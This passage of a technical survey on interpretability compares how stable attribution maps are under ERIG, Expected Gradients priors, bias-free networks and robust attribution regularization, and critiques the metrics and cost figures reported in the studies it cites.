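| ERIG | 1.98 ms | 0.40 s |
| Blur IG | 9.37 ms | 1.9 s |
| Guided IG | 31.68 ms | 6.3 s |

All five methods use the same number of gradient evaluations. Guided IG takes 20 times as long as IG because its steps must run one after another. Blur IG also has to blur the image at every step. Squaring the gradients and applying the softmax make ERIG about 25% slower than IG.

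### How much of the lead comes from small, even scores

On ResNet101, ERIG's max sensitivity is about 8,000 times lower than IG's, but its RIS is only 28 times lower. The remaining factor of about 280 arises because the norm of ERIG's maps is smaller than that of IG's by roughly the same factor, which lowers max sensitivity without making the maps more stable. IDGI shows the same pattern, with a max sensitivity 69 times lower than IG's and an RIS only 1.6 times lower.

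Myana and colleagues report that ERIG is about 55 times as stable as the next-best method, averaged over the six models and three measures. Two of those measures depend on the size of the scores. On the third, RIS, ERIG leads Blur IG by a factor of 1.4 to 13, averaging about 7. But on photographs of pets, ERIG had the best max sensitivity of six methods on a vision transformer called ViT-B and the worst RIS, at 26.0 against 10.2 for IG. Combined with SmoothGrad on ViT-Base, ERIG again had the best max sensitivity and the worst RIS (38.0) of the five combinations tested.

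RIS removes the effect of small scores but not of even ones, as the three-feature example showed. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how even ERIG's maps are. On ResNet101, the perturbations had a length of about 22. If the pixel values had a typical size of 1, as they do after the usual preprocessing, the input had a length of about 388, so the perturbations changed it by about 6%. An RIS of 1.07 means the map also changed by about 6%. That change had a length of 0.000086, so the map had a length of about 0.0014. A map whose 150,528 scores add up to 0.5 has a length of at least 0.5/388 ≈ 0.0013, and only a completely even map is that short. The average ERIG map is therefore close to even if f is the class probability and typically rises by 0.5 or more along the path.

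The estimate divides one average by another, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It also fits poorly with another result from Myana and colleagues, who found that ERIG's shares are about as concentrated as IDGI's where the output rises fastest. By the same rough calculation, though, IDGI's maps are six or seven times longer than ERIG's.

A component that is the same for every feature does not show in a heat map, because plotting software rescales the scores to fill the colour range. The viewer mostly sees the differences between scores, and RIS hardly measures how stable those differences are.

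The faithfulness scores show that these differences contain information. ERIG's insertion scores are within 0.015 of IDGI's on five of the six models, and higher on MobileNetV4, at 0.412 against 0.283. Its deletion scores are within 0.026 of IDGI's on all six. Both methods beat IG on insertion and deletion on every model, while Guided IG's deletion scores are worse than IG's on every model. But the tests use only the order of the attribution scores, and at high temperatures ERIG ranks features by a sum of squared gradients much like IDGI's, so similar results are expected however even the map is. Myana and colleagues found lower faithfulness at the highest temperatures. Rounding may explain part of this, because it can make almost equal shares identical.

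Like max sensitivity, the noise measure has the limitation that it depends on the scale of the attribution scores. It is minus the base-10 logarithm of the estimated variance of pixel-to-pixel fluctuations in the map, so dividing every score by 10 improves the result by 2 units. ERIG leads the next-best method by 6.7 to 10.5 units. With ERIG left out, the measure's rank correlation across models and methods is at least 0.84 with max sensitivity but only about 0.2 with RIS.

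A variant called signed ERIG offers indirect evidence about the even component. It multiplies each share by the sign of the gradient, so the shares keep their size but no longer form an even positive background. On ResNet101 its max sensitivity is 0.0042, still far below IG's 0.687. But its RIS is 41.6, worse than IG's 30.3 and about 39 times that of ordinary ERIG. Signed ERIG also has a worse RIS than Blur IG on five of the six models. The worse RIS could come from losing the even background, or from gradients near zero, which can change sign after a tiny perturbation.

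### The adversarial test

Besides testing random perturbations, Myana and colleagues attacked the maps directly. They started from three random perturbations per image and took 100 steps in the direction that most reduced the cosine similarity between the original and altered maps, while keeping the predicted class unchanged. As in the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, they replaced ReLU with softplus to find the perturbations and measured the results on the original network.

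They attacked only IG, IDGI and ERIG. Guided IG's path changes in jumps, which gives the attack no useful gradient, and attacking Blur IG would have taken too much computation. The median relative change under attack over the images, measured like RIS, ranged across the six models from 1.0 to 14.2 for ERIG, 40 to 78 for IDGI and 41 to 117 for IG.

ERIG's advantage thus extends to deliberate attacks, but an attack on cosine similarity cannot show whether the advantage comes from even scores. A map that splits f(x) − f(b) equally among the features would have a similarity of 1 under every perturbation that keeps the total positive, so this kind of attack could not find a direction that lowers the similarity. An attacker could still reorder the features in a nearly even map while barely changing its similarity to the original.

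The best evidence that ERIG's maps contain more than an even background comes from FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird pictures with labelled body parts. One test checks whether the scores shift to the parts typical of a class when the user asks for that class to be explained. The equal-split map would score 0.5, because changing the class multiplies all its part scores by the same factor. ERIG scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on three models, slightly better than IG and IDGI. The ranking of body parts is therefore informative on these models, but the test does not measure whether the ranking stays the same when the input changes.

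Myana and colleagues do not report top-k intersection or rank correlation between the original and perturbed maps, either of which would directly measure how stable the ranking is. Subtracting the equal share (f(x) − f(b))/n from every score before computing RIS would remove the uniform component of the attributions. Both checks could use the maps from the existing experiment, with no more gradient evaluations.

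## Putting the attribution map in the training loss (Expected Gradients)

SmoothGrad, the path methods and ERIG all explain a network as its training left it. Myana and colleagues trace part of the irregularity of attribution maps to that training. Standard loss functions reward correct predictions but place no constraint on the input gradient, which comes to resemble white noise as networks get deeper. An extra term in the loss can supply the constraint. Training then minimises

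L(θ; X, y) + λ × Ω(Φ(θ, X)),

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is the usual loss on the inputs X with labels y, and Φ(θ, X) contains the attribution maps of the training examples. The function Ω is large for maps with an unwanted property, such as graininess, and λ sets how much this matters relative to accuracy. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, call the extra term an attribution prior. The name comes from statistics: minimising the sum amounts to finding the most probable weights if, before seeing any data, one considers maps with a high Ω improbable.

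### Penalising gradients on irrelevant features

The earliest attribution prior used the plain input gradient. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) wanted to stop classifiers from relying on features that people know to be irrelevant. An annotator sets Aₙᵢ to 1 if feature i should not matter for training example n, and to 0 otherwise. The loss then includes the term

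λ₁ × Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²,

where ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The term only shrinks gradients on irrelevant features. Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on relevant ones, because these should be small when an input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Log probabilities worked better than probabilities, perhaps because the gradient of a probability almost vanishes when the model is confident. In the two-class case, if p is the probability of the first class, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the log-odds, so it stays large for confident predictions and vanishes only near p = ½.

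One test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% in the test, compared with 96% for the same design on digits without squares. Penalising gradients on the squares solved the problem. On artificial 5 × 5 images that a network could classify by either of two rules, the network always learned the same rule, and the penalty made it learn the other. Switching rules took annotations on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, though 50 were enough if every training batch included them.

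When every feature is marked, the term penalises the whole gradient. Drucker and Le Cun did this in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data.

A gradient penalty can miss a feature's influence for the same reason a gradient map can. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a penalty on it is also zero and does nothing to reduce the output's dependence on x.

### A gradient of a gradient

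Training lowers the loss by following its derivative with respect to the weights. The attribution map already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so each update has to differentiate twice. The one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x) shows what this involves. Its input gradient is H′(w·x) w, so a penalty on the squared length of the gradient equals H′(w·x)² ‖w‖². The derivative of the penalty with respect to w is

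2H′(w·x)² w + 2H′(w·x) H″(w·x) ‖w‖² x.

The first term shrinks the weights. The second moves the input to a flatter part of the activation function. With ReLU, H″ is zero away from the kink, so only the first term remains. Training can then shrink the weights of active units, but the penalty provides no signal about which units should be active.

Software computes such derivatives by double backpropagation, which runs a forward pass and a backward pass to obtain the map, then a second backward pass through both. The intermediate values of the first two passes must stay in memory until the last one finishes. Each gradient in the map adds roughly two gradient evaluations to each update, one to compute it and one to differentiate it.

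### Expected Gradients

IG in the loss would remove the blind spot, but computing a full IG map for every training example would slow training drastically. Erion and colleagues replaced the integral with random sampling. Their method, Expected Gradients (EG), also replaces the single baseline with the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ],

where b is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. To estimate the map, one draws k pairs of b and α, computes the expression for each pair, and averages the results. This takes k gradient evaluations.

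If the only baseline in the example with x = 2 is 0, a draw with α below ½ lands on the slope and gives 2 × 1 = 2, and any other draw gives 0. The average is 1, the correct IG score. A single draw therefore gives the feature a nonzero score half the time, whereas the gradient at x = 2 is always 0.

EG averages IG maps over many baselines and keeps IG's axioms once it has converged. Its scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the model's average output on the data. Black pixels can get non-zero scores because most baselines are not black there. On a synthetic dataset with correlated features, EG beat IG on 17 of 18 tests that remove or keep features in order of their scores. Most margins were small, such as 3.731 against 3.667, and the 18 tests are variations on one idea applied to one model, so they are weaker evidence than the published p-value of 0.00007 suggests.

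Explaining a prediction after training requires many more samples than a training update does. On that dataset, the maps stabilized after 100 to 200 draws, so EG needs about as many gradient evaluations per explanation as IG.

### One sample per update

Erion and colleagues found that k = 1 can be enough during training. They argue that the errors in these noisy estimates average out over thousands of updates, as errors in the loss gradient do when training on small batches. With k = 1, each image uses another image from the same batch as its baseline, so training reads no extra data, and every training example serves as a baseline over one pass through the data.

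The analogy is exact only if Ω is linear in the attribution scores. Most priors use squares or absolute values. Let d be the difference between the scores of two neighbouring pixels as estimated from one draw. Then

E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d),

and with k draws the last term becomes Var(d)/k. If d is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true EG scores of the two pixels are equal and a smoothness prior should leave them alone. But the expected absolute difference is 1 with one draw, 0.5 with two, and 0.14 with 32. One-sample training therefore pursues a stricter goal, in which neighbouring pixels have similar scores at every point on every path.

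With a smoothness prior, the stricter goal still favors smoother attributions. A sparsity prior could work less well because it depends on a clear contrast between important and unimportant features, and sampling noise inflates the average absolute score of features that contribute little. Erion and colleagues used one sample per update for images, 10 for gene data and 100 for a sparsity prior on patient data.

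### A smoothness prior on images

The image prior adds up the absolute differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels:

Ω = Σ |φ(r + 1, c) − φ(r, c)| + |φ(r, c + 1) − φ(r, c)|,

where φ(r, c) is the score of the pixel in row r and column c. The researchers first divided each map by its standard deviation. Otherwise, training could have lowered the penalty by shrinking all the scores, which would not make the map any smoother to look at.

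They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned a pretrained VGG16 on ImageNet. For the main CIFAR-10 result, they chose the λ that gave the smoothest maps while keeping test accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. A second version allowed a drop in accuracy of only 1%.

| Dataset and setting | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy with the prior |
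|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% loss allowed | 93.0% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% loss allowed | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| ImageNet, 1 epoch of fine-tuning | 70.9% | 69.9% |
| ImageNet, 1.25 epochs | 70.9% | 67.4% |

The maps looked smoother and often followed the object's outline more closely. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned network's IG and plain gradient maps changed in the same way, which suggests that training changed how the network uses pixels and did not merely adapt it to one attribution method.

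The researchers then added Gaussian noise to the test images and measured accuracy, averaged over five training runs. At high noise levels on CIFAR-10, the network with the 10% allowance was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. A network trained with the same smoothness penalty on plain gradients was less accurate than the EG network. With the 1% allowance, both penalties gave only small improvements, and on MNIST Erion and colleagues describe the two as similar. Most of the benefit of EG over plain gradients appeared in a network that had lost eight percentage points of accuracy on clean images. The comparison also somewhat favours the regularised networks, because the researchers used test accuracy to choose λ.

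### Priors on gene expression and mortality data

The gene experiment predicted how strongly 145 cancer drugs act on cells from 218 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The prior came from a published network of interacting genes:

Ω = Σ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)²,

where Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between genes i and j, and φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute score of gene i over the data. It encourages the model to give related genes similar importance. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers in the ordinary way, then added five epochs that alternated between the usual loss and the prior. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data.

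Over 10 training runs, the prior significantly increased the share of variance the model explained on new patients (p = 0.002). The controls suggest that the biological information caused this improvement. A randomly rewired gene network gave no significant improvement (p = 0.23), and neither did the extra epochs without the prior (p = 0.76) or the same penalty on plain gradients.

The highest-scored genes of the regularised network were over-represented in 155 known biological pathways, compared with two for the ordinary network. This difference is less impressive than it sounds, because the prior spreads credit over linked genes, which tend to belong to the same pathways. An ordinary network can use just one gene from a correlated group.

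The third experiment predicted ten-year survival from 118 medical features, with only 100 patients for training and 100 for tuning. The prior maximised the Gini coefficient of the average absolute scores, a measure of inequality that is zero if all features have the same score and close to one if a single feature has all of it. Unlike a penalty on the sum of the scores, it can't be satisfied by making all of them smaller. Erion and colleagues repeated the experiment on 200 random subsets drawn from 13,000 patients. The prior gave more accurate predictions and sparser models than penalties on the weights or on the gradients, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The subsets came from one survey and shared most of their test patients, so the repetitions weren't fully independent.

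### Smooth maps and stable maps

All three experiments tested predictions. In the image experiment, Erion and colleagues added noise to the input only to see whether the network still chose the right class. They did not compare an image's attribution map before and after a small change to the image, so they did not measure stability or adversarial robustness. They also did not run insertion or deletion tests on the regularised image networks.

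A smooth map can be unstable. In the two-unit model f(x) = H(u·x) + H(v·x), a smoothness prior could turn u into a soft highlight on the left of the image and v into one on the right. A perturbation that flattens the first unit and steepens the second would then move the attribution from left to right. The prior would not penalize this change, because the map would be equally smooth before and after, but the top-k intersection could fall to zero. A map can also be stable without being smooth, such as a checkerboard of scores that never changes.

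The robustness to noise suggests that the maps may be more stable, since a network whose output hardly responds to noise tends to have smaller gradients. But smaller gradients lower max sensitivity partly by making the scores themselves smaller. A sparsity prior could also worsen RIS with elementwise division, because it drives many scores close to zero.

### What training with a prior costs

Early reports differ widely on how much time and memory this training takes. Liu and Avci reported a thirtyfold slowdown with IG in the loss, even though, as Erion and colleagues point out, they backpropagated those gradients through only part of the network. Another group left EG out of a comparison on skin cancer images because they considered it too slow and too memory-intensive. When Erion and colleagues repeated the test on a full VGG16 network with batches of four images, EG ran faster and used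 less memory than the other group's method, and took about as long as Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty. Erion and colleagues suspect that the other group used far more than one sample per update.

In 2021, Hesse and colleagues repeated the mortality experiment with different numbers of samples, k, and compared EG with their own one-pass attribution method, which they apply to a network without bias terms. EG needed about 32 samples to match the accuracy of the model trained with the one-pass method, and was slightly better with more.

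They then timed both methods on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, in batches of two:

| Method in the prior | Time per update | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| EG, 32 samples | 1.12 s | 14.57 GB |
| One-pass attribution | 0.0086 s | 4.21 GB |
| Ratio | about 130 | 3.46 |

At this rate, training that takes days with the one-pass method would take months with EG. However, the figure of 130 assumes 32 samples, a number that Hesse and colleagues found necessary on a table of medical data and carried over to photographs, where Erion and colleagues had used one sample. The number of gradient evaluations also explains only part of the ratio. By the rough count above, an update takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 evaluations with EG and three with the one-pass method, a ratio of about 22. The remaining factor of six must come from elsewhere, such as the implementation or the very small batches.

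On the CIFAR-10 schedule of 8.96 million evaluations used earlier to compare training methods, a prior adds about 18 million evaluations with one sample and 573 million with 32, by the same count. One sample therefore needs fewer than a curvature penalty (27 million), while 32 samples need well over the 358 million for adversarial training. The number of explanations needed to offset these extra evaluations is unknown, because it depends on how much smoothing the regularised network's maps still need.

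### Networks without bias terms

Hesse and colleagues' remedy is to choose a network for which the IG integral has an exact solution. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias, and applies an activation function. Without the bias, multiplying the layer's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). Average and max pooling have the same property, and so does any stack of such layers. Therefore

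f(αx) = α f(x) for every α > 0.

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ, and using the chain rule on the left, gives

α × ∂f(αx)/∂xᵢ = α × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ,

where the derivative on the left is taken at the point αx. Dividing by α shows that the gradient is the same at αx as at x. The straight path from a zero baseline to x consists of exactly these points, so the integral in IG averages identical values and

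IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

One gradient evaluation therefore gives the exact IG map, which satisfies all of IG's axioms. If scaling the input by α scales the output by αᵐ instead, the same steps give this expression divided by m.

On ordinary networks, the product of input and gradient is a poor substitute for IG. Hesse and colleagues measured an average relative difference of 79% to 98% between the two on three ImageNet networks. After they removed the bias terms and retrained, the difference fell to at most 1.2%, which they attribute to numerical error in IG. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the five highest-scored:

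| Network | With bias | Without bias |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% |

Hesse and colleagues call the loss marginal. For the ResNet-50, the best of the three networks, it means about 19% more errors.

The method also restricts the architecture. Smooth activation functions such as softplus and the softmax attention in transformers do not scale in the required way. The ResNet-50 was a variant without normalisation layers. A network without biases always returns zero for a zero input, and zero is the only baseline for which the formula holds. Features close to zero get low scores whether or not they matter. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour from each image, these features are the pixels closest to that average.

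The formula guarantees stability only when the input is scaled. If a change in contrast multiplies the input by α, every attribution score is also multiplied by α, so the map keeps its pattern and changes by the same proportion as the input. Reducing the contrast left the accuracy of the bias-free AlexNet unchanged but sharply lowered that of the ordinary one. Under any other change to the input, the map can jump, because it relies on a single gradient of a ReLU network, which can change abruptly at a kink.

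### Attribution priors in 2025 and 2026

The accuracy and timing figures above come from studies published between 2017 and 2021. More recent work applies priors to language models and transformers.

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to recognise what a customer wants from a short message. Its attribution prior penalises the squared distance between the model's own IG scores and a target score for each word. In one version, the targets were the IG scores that a first model, trained without the prior, gave on the training data. A hybrid version averaged these scores with scores derived from a larger language model, Llama 3, or took the highest score for each word. One method for deriving the Llama scores, called CAP, gives Llama the list of possible classes, hides random words, and records how its confidence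 in the correct class changes.

The results on Banking77, a set of 13,083 banking queries in 77 classes, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on altered queries | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 92.63% | 70.29% | 56.73 | 35.87 |
| IG prior | 93.02% | 77.91% | 61.75 | 32.81 |
| Hybrid prior | 93.51% | 84.97% | 68.21 | 23.98 |

Comprehensiveness is the percentage drop in the model's confidence after removing the important words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, so lower is better. Here the prior improved faithfulness without reducing accuracy, unlike the smoothness prior on images.

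GPT-4o altered the queries by adding or substituting keywords from a competing class. CAP chose the keywords and also supplied part of the hybrid prior, so this test may favour the hybrid model. The IG version has no such link to the test and still gained almost eight points. With only five training examples per class, it gained less, rising from 53.82% to 56.57%. These measures cover predictions and faithfulness, but none compares the word scores before and after a change to the query.

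Other researchers have tried to avoid double backpropagation. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) describes a network that computes derivatives layer by layer during the forward pass and adds their squared size at each layer to the loss. An ordinary ReLU network's largest input gradients were nearly three times as large as those of a network trained this way. Training still has to differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights, but this takes only one ordinary backward pass. If each layer stores its derivatives with respect to every input feature, the storage grows with the number of features, which would be manageable for the 118 columns of the mortality data but not for the 150,528 values of a colour image. Mehrpanah and colleagues think curvature penalties and adversarial training, which they also link to second derivatives, require too much computation and memory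 for large models.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) measures stability directly. It regularises the attributions of two vision transformers so that they remain consistent when the image is transformed geometrically. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised the stability score (higher is better) from 0.14 to 0.27 for the smaller network, ViT-B/16, and from 0.15 to 0.23 for the larger, ViT-L/16, but slightly reduced accuracy. The paper also shows maps before and after flipping the image from left to right, and the highlighted regions match more closely after regularised training.

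Consistency under flips does not guarantee stability under small changes, because a flip changes almost every pixel by a large amount. For example, if g(x) is the average of a ReLU network's outputs for an image x and its mirror image, then g gives both images the same output, and their gradient maps are exact mirror images of each other. But the gradient of g still jumps wherever x or its mirror image crosses a kink of the original network.

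## Training against changes in the attribution map (robust attribution regularization)

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, added a penalty to the training loss for attribution maps that change when the input barely does. For each training input, their method searches for the small perturbation that changes the attributions most, then updates the weights to reduce that change. An attribution prior does not penalise such changes because it scores one map at a time.

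### The objective

Let ℓ(x) be the loss on the input x with its correct label. For each training input, the method minimises

ℓ(x) + λ × max ‖IG_ℓ(x → x′)‖₁,

where the maximum covers every input x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each feature. IG_ℓ(x → x′) is an IG map of the loss, with the original input as the baseline and the perturbed input as the endpoint, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute scores. Chen and colleagues call this version IG-NORM. A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, trains on the perturbed input and minimises the maximum of ℓ(x′) + β‖IG_ℓ(x → x′)‖₁.

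The penalty resembles the change in the map that a user would see, but the two can differ. For f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0), moving the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) raises the IG scores from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.55), an increase of 0.05 each. IG from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) gives (0.1, 0), because only the first feature moved. The score changes and these attributions both sum to 0.1, but the penalty does not include the change in the second feature's score.

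The penalty also depends on the size of the gradients. If the loss is linear with weights w, its gradient map never changes, yet the penalty is ε‖w‖₁. Training can lower the penalty just by shrinking the weights.

### Adversarial training as a special case

Adversarial training minimises the largest loss in the neighbourhood, max ℓ(x′). The same objective results from setting λ = 1 and replacing the sum of absolute scores with the plain sum. By completeness, the plain sum is ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), so

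ℓ(x) + max (ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)) = max ℓ(x′).

Scores of opposite sign cancel in the plain sum. If a perturbation contributes +5 to the loss through one pixel and −5 through another, the loss stays the same and adversarial training has nothing to correct. A network trained this way can therefore learn to keep its predictions steady while its attributions change. IG-NORM sums the absolute values of the scores, so its penalty for this perturbation is 10.

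For a one-layer classifier, the two objectives are the same when λ = 1. Suppose the loss is g(−y w·x), where y is +1 or −1 and g is convex and never decreases, as in logistic regression. The worst perturbation moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so no attribution score is negative. The plain sum of the scores therefore equals the sum of their absolute values, and both objectives become g(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁).

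Chen and colleagues also recover the older gradient penalty by replacing the integral with a single gradient at x. The largest possible sum of absolute scores is then ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁.

### The search and its cost

The search starts at a random point in the neighbourhood. At each step it computes the derivative of the penalty with respect to x′, moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the penalty, and clips the result to the limit ε. After the last step, the method holds x′ fixed, recomputes the IG map with more points, and updates the weights.

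Both stages differentiate an IG map, so each gradient in the map takes about two gradient evaluations, as with attribution priors. The table gives the resulting counts for the published settings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (photographs of 17 kinds of flower). The last two columns include one evaluation for the ordinary loss.

| Dataset | Search steps | IG points per search step | IG points in the update | Evaluations per image, IG-NORM | Evaluations per image, adversarial training |
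|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 10 | 50 | 901 | 41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 10 | 50 | 501 | 21 |
| GTSRB and Flower | 7 | 5 | 50 | 171 | 8 |

IG-NORM takes 21 to 24 times as many evaluations as adversarial training with the same number of search steps. On the CIFAR-10 schedule used in earlier sections, even the setting with the fewest evaluations would add about 1.5 billion, compared with 358 million for 40-step adversarial training.

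The optimisation also worked poorly. On MNIST, the ordinary loss typically ended near 1 while the IG term stayed between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect that numerical instability in the second derivatives was the cause, and found that training became very unstable as networks got deeper. In a ReLU network, the only curvature the search can use comes from the loss function applied to the network's output, so the search has no information about nearby kinks.

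### The enhanced regularizers

*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) keeps the search of IG-SUM-NORM but changes the penalty in the weight update. One of the penalty's two terms depends on the direction in which each pixel's score changes. Let A be a pixel's IG score for the correct class and ΔA its change under the perturbation. If ΔA has the opposite sign to A, the pixel adds |ΔA| to the penalty. If the change strengthens the existing score, the pixel adds only |A × ΔA|, which is much smaller when |A| is well below 1, as it is for most scores for a class probability.

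The other term compares the maps of the correct class and the most likely wrong class. It applies a softmax to each map and measures how far the result is from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training rewards an uneven map for the correct class and an even one for the wrong class.

As printed, this second term is very weak. A map with a score of 1 at one of its 784 pixels and 0 at the rest has a KL divergence of 0.0009, because the softmax of 783 zeros and a 1 is nearly uniform. The term can matter only if a map contains large positive and negative scores that cancel.

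Sarkar and colleagues report that training with their method took at most 20 to 25% longer than with Chen and colleagues' method. Computing two additional 50-point IG maps per update would increase the number of evaluations by about 21% on MNIST, but would more than double it on GTSRB and Flower, where the search is short.

### Results from 2019 and 2020

Both papers tested the trained networks with the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, on a scale of 0 to 1, and by at most 8 for the other datasets, on a scale of 0 to 255. The first table gives the top-k intersection between the IG maps before and after the attack, with k = 1,000 for Flower and 100 for the other datasets.

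| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | Enhanced regularizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6% | 62.6% | 71.4% | 72.5% | 81.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0% | 46.1% | 59.2% | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| GTSRB | 54.2% | 68.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| Flower | 8.1% | 55.9% | 64.7% | 66.3% | 69.5% |

The second gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pixel pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it.

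| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | Enhanced regularizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| GTSRB | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Flower | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The third gives accuracy on unperturbed test images.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | Enhanced regularizers |
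|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% | 85.7% | 85.1% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| GTSRB | 98.6% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| Flower | 86.8% | 83.8% | 85.3% | 82.4% | 83.1% |

Adversarial training alone provides much of the improvement, most clearly on Flower. The regularized networks usually do even better, with about the same accuracy. Top-k intersection and rank correlation ignore the size of the scores, so smaller scores alone cannot explain these gains.

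However, IG-NORM has a slightly lower rank correlation than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and Flower. When Chen and colleagues used plain gradient maps instead of IG, adversarial training also beat IG-SUM-NORM on Fashion-MNIST, with a top-k intersection of 58.4% against 54.9%.

Differences of a few percentage points may not be meaningful. Chen and colleagues trained IG-NORM on MNIST with ten settings for the number of IG points in the update, from 10 to 100. Top-k intersection varied between 59.7% and 71.4% with no clear trend, and the table contains the best of the ten results. The Flower test set has only 136 images, so the accuracy gap between ordinary training and IG-SUM-NORM amounts to six images. The same baseline figures also appear as averages in one of the two papers and as medians in the other.

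The choice of network can affect attribution robustness more than the choice of regularizer. With a larger network on Flower, Sarkar and colleagues report a top-k intersection of 80.8% for adversarial training and 95.5% for their method. Adversarial training alone on the larger network scored higher than every method on the smaller one.

Neither paper reports a deletion or insertion test. Sarkar and colleagues instead compared each network's maps with those of an ordinarily trained network. On Flower, Spearman's rank correlation was 0.90 for their method, 0.80 for Chen and colleagues' and 0.72 for adversarial training. This shows that the maps changed little, but a map that accurately describes the ordinarily trained network may describe the new one poorly. Sarkar and colleagues also asked ten people which of the three maps was truest to the object, and on Flower 70% chose the map from their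 method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct.

### Does a shift of one pixel matter?

All of these top-k figures treat a highlight that moves by one pixel as a complete loss. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) that this overstates fragility and can make random noise look like a strong attack. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves observed that random noise shifted local patches but left the overall shape of the maps intact, which supports this argument.

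Their alternative, LENS, gives credit for near misses. Let S be the top k pixels before the perturbation, T the top k after it, and N_w(T) all pixels within w rows and w columns of a pixel in T. The precision version of LENS is

|S ∩ N_w(T)| / k,

which is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby. The recall version exchanges S and T, and w = 0 gives ordinary top-k intersection. For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues first average each map over small windows.

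On ordinarily trained MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks under the top-k attack, LENS precision with w = 1 was above 90%, while ordinary top-k intersection was near 40%. The attack had mostly moved highlights to neighbouring pixels.

But near misses are also more likely than exact matches to occur by chance. A pixel and its neighbours form a block of nine. If 100 top pixels lay at random in a 28 × 28 image, about 70% of such blocks would contain at least one of them. Two unrelated scattered maps would therefore score about 70% on LENS, compared with 13% on top-k intersection, so a LENS score of 90% is only about 20 percentage points above chance.

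The same calculation is possible for a flower photograph in the paper, assuming 128 × 128 pixels, the size that Chen and colleagues used, and k = 1,000:

| Measure | Attacked photograph | Two randomly scattered maps |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k intersection | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| LENS precision, w = 1 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| LENS precision, w = 2 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Random scatter is an imperfect baseline because the top pixels of real maps form clumps, so their neighbourhoods cover less of the picture than those of scattered pixels. Still, the rise from 0.14 to 0.62 is not in itself evidence that the attack did little. LENS scores need a chance level for comparison, ideally from maps of unrelated images. The measure also requires features that have neighbours, so it doesn't apply to most tabular data.

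Kamath and colleagues also found that adversarially trained models had more robust attributions on small datasets, but not on larger ones. The results from 2019 and 2020 may therefore not hold on larger datasets, because they come from four small ones.

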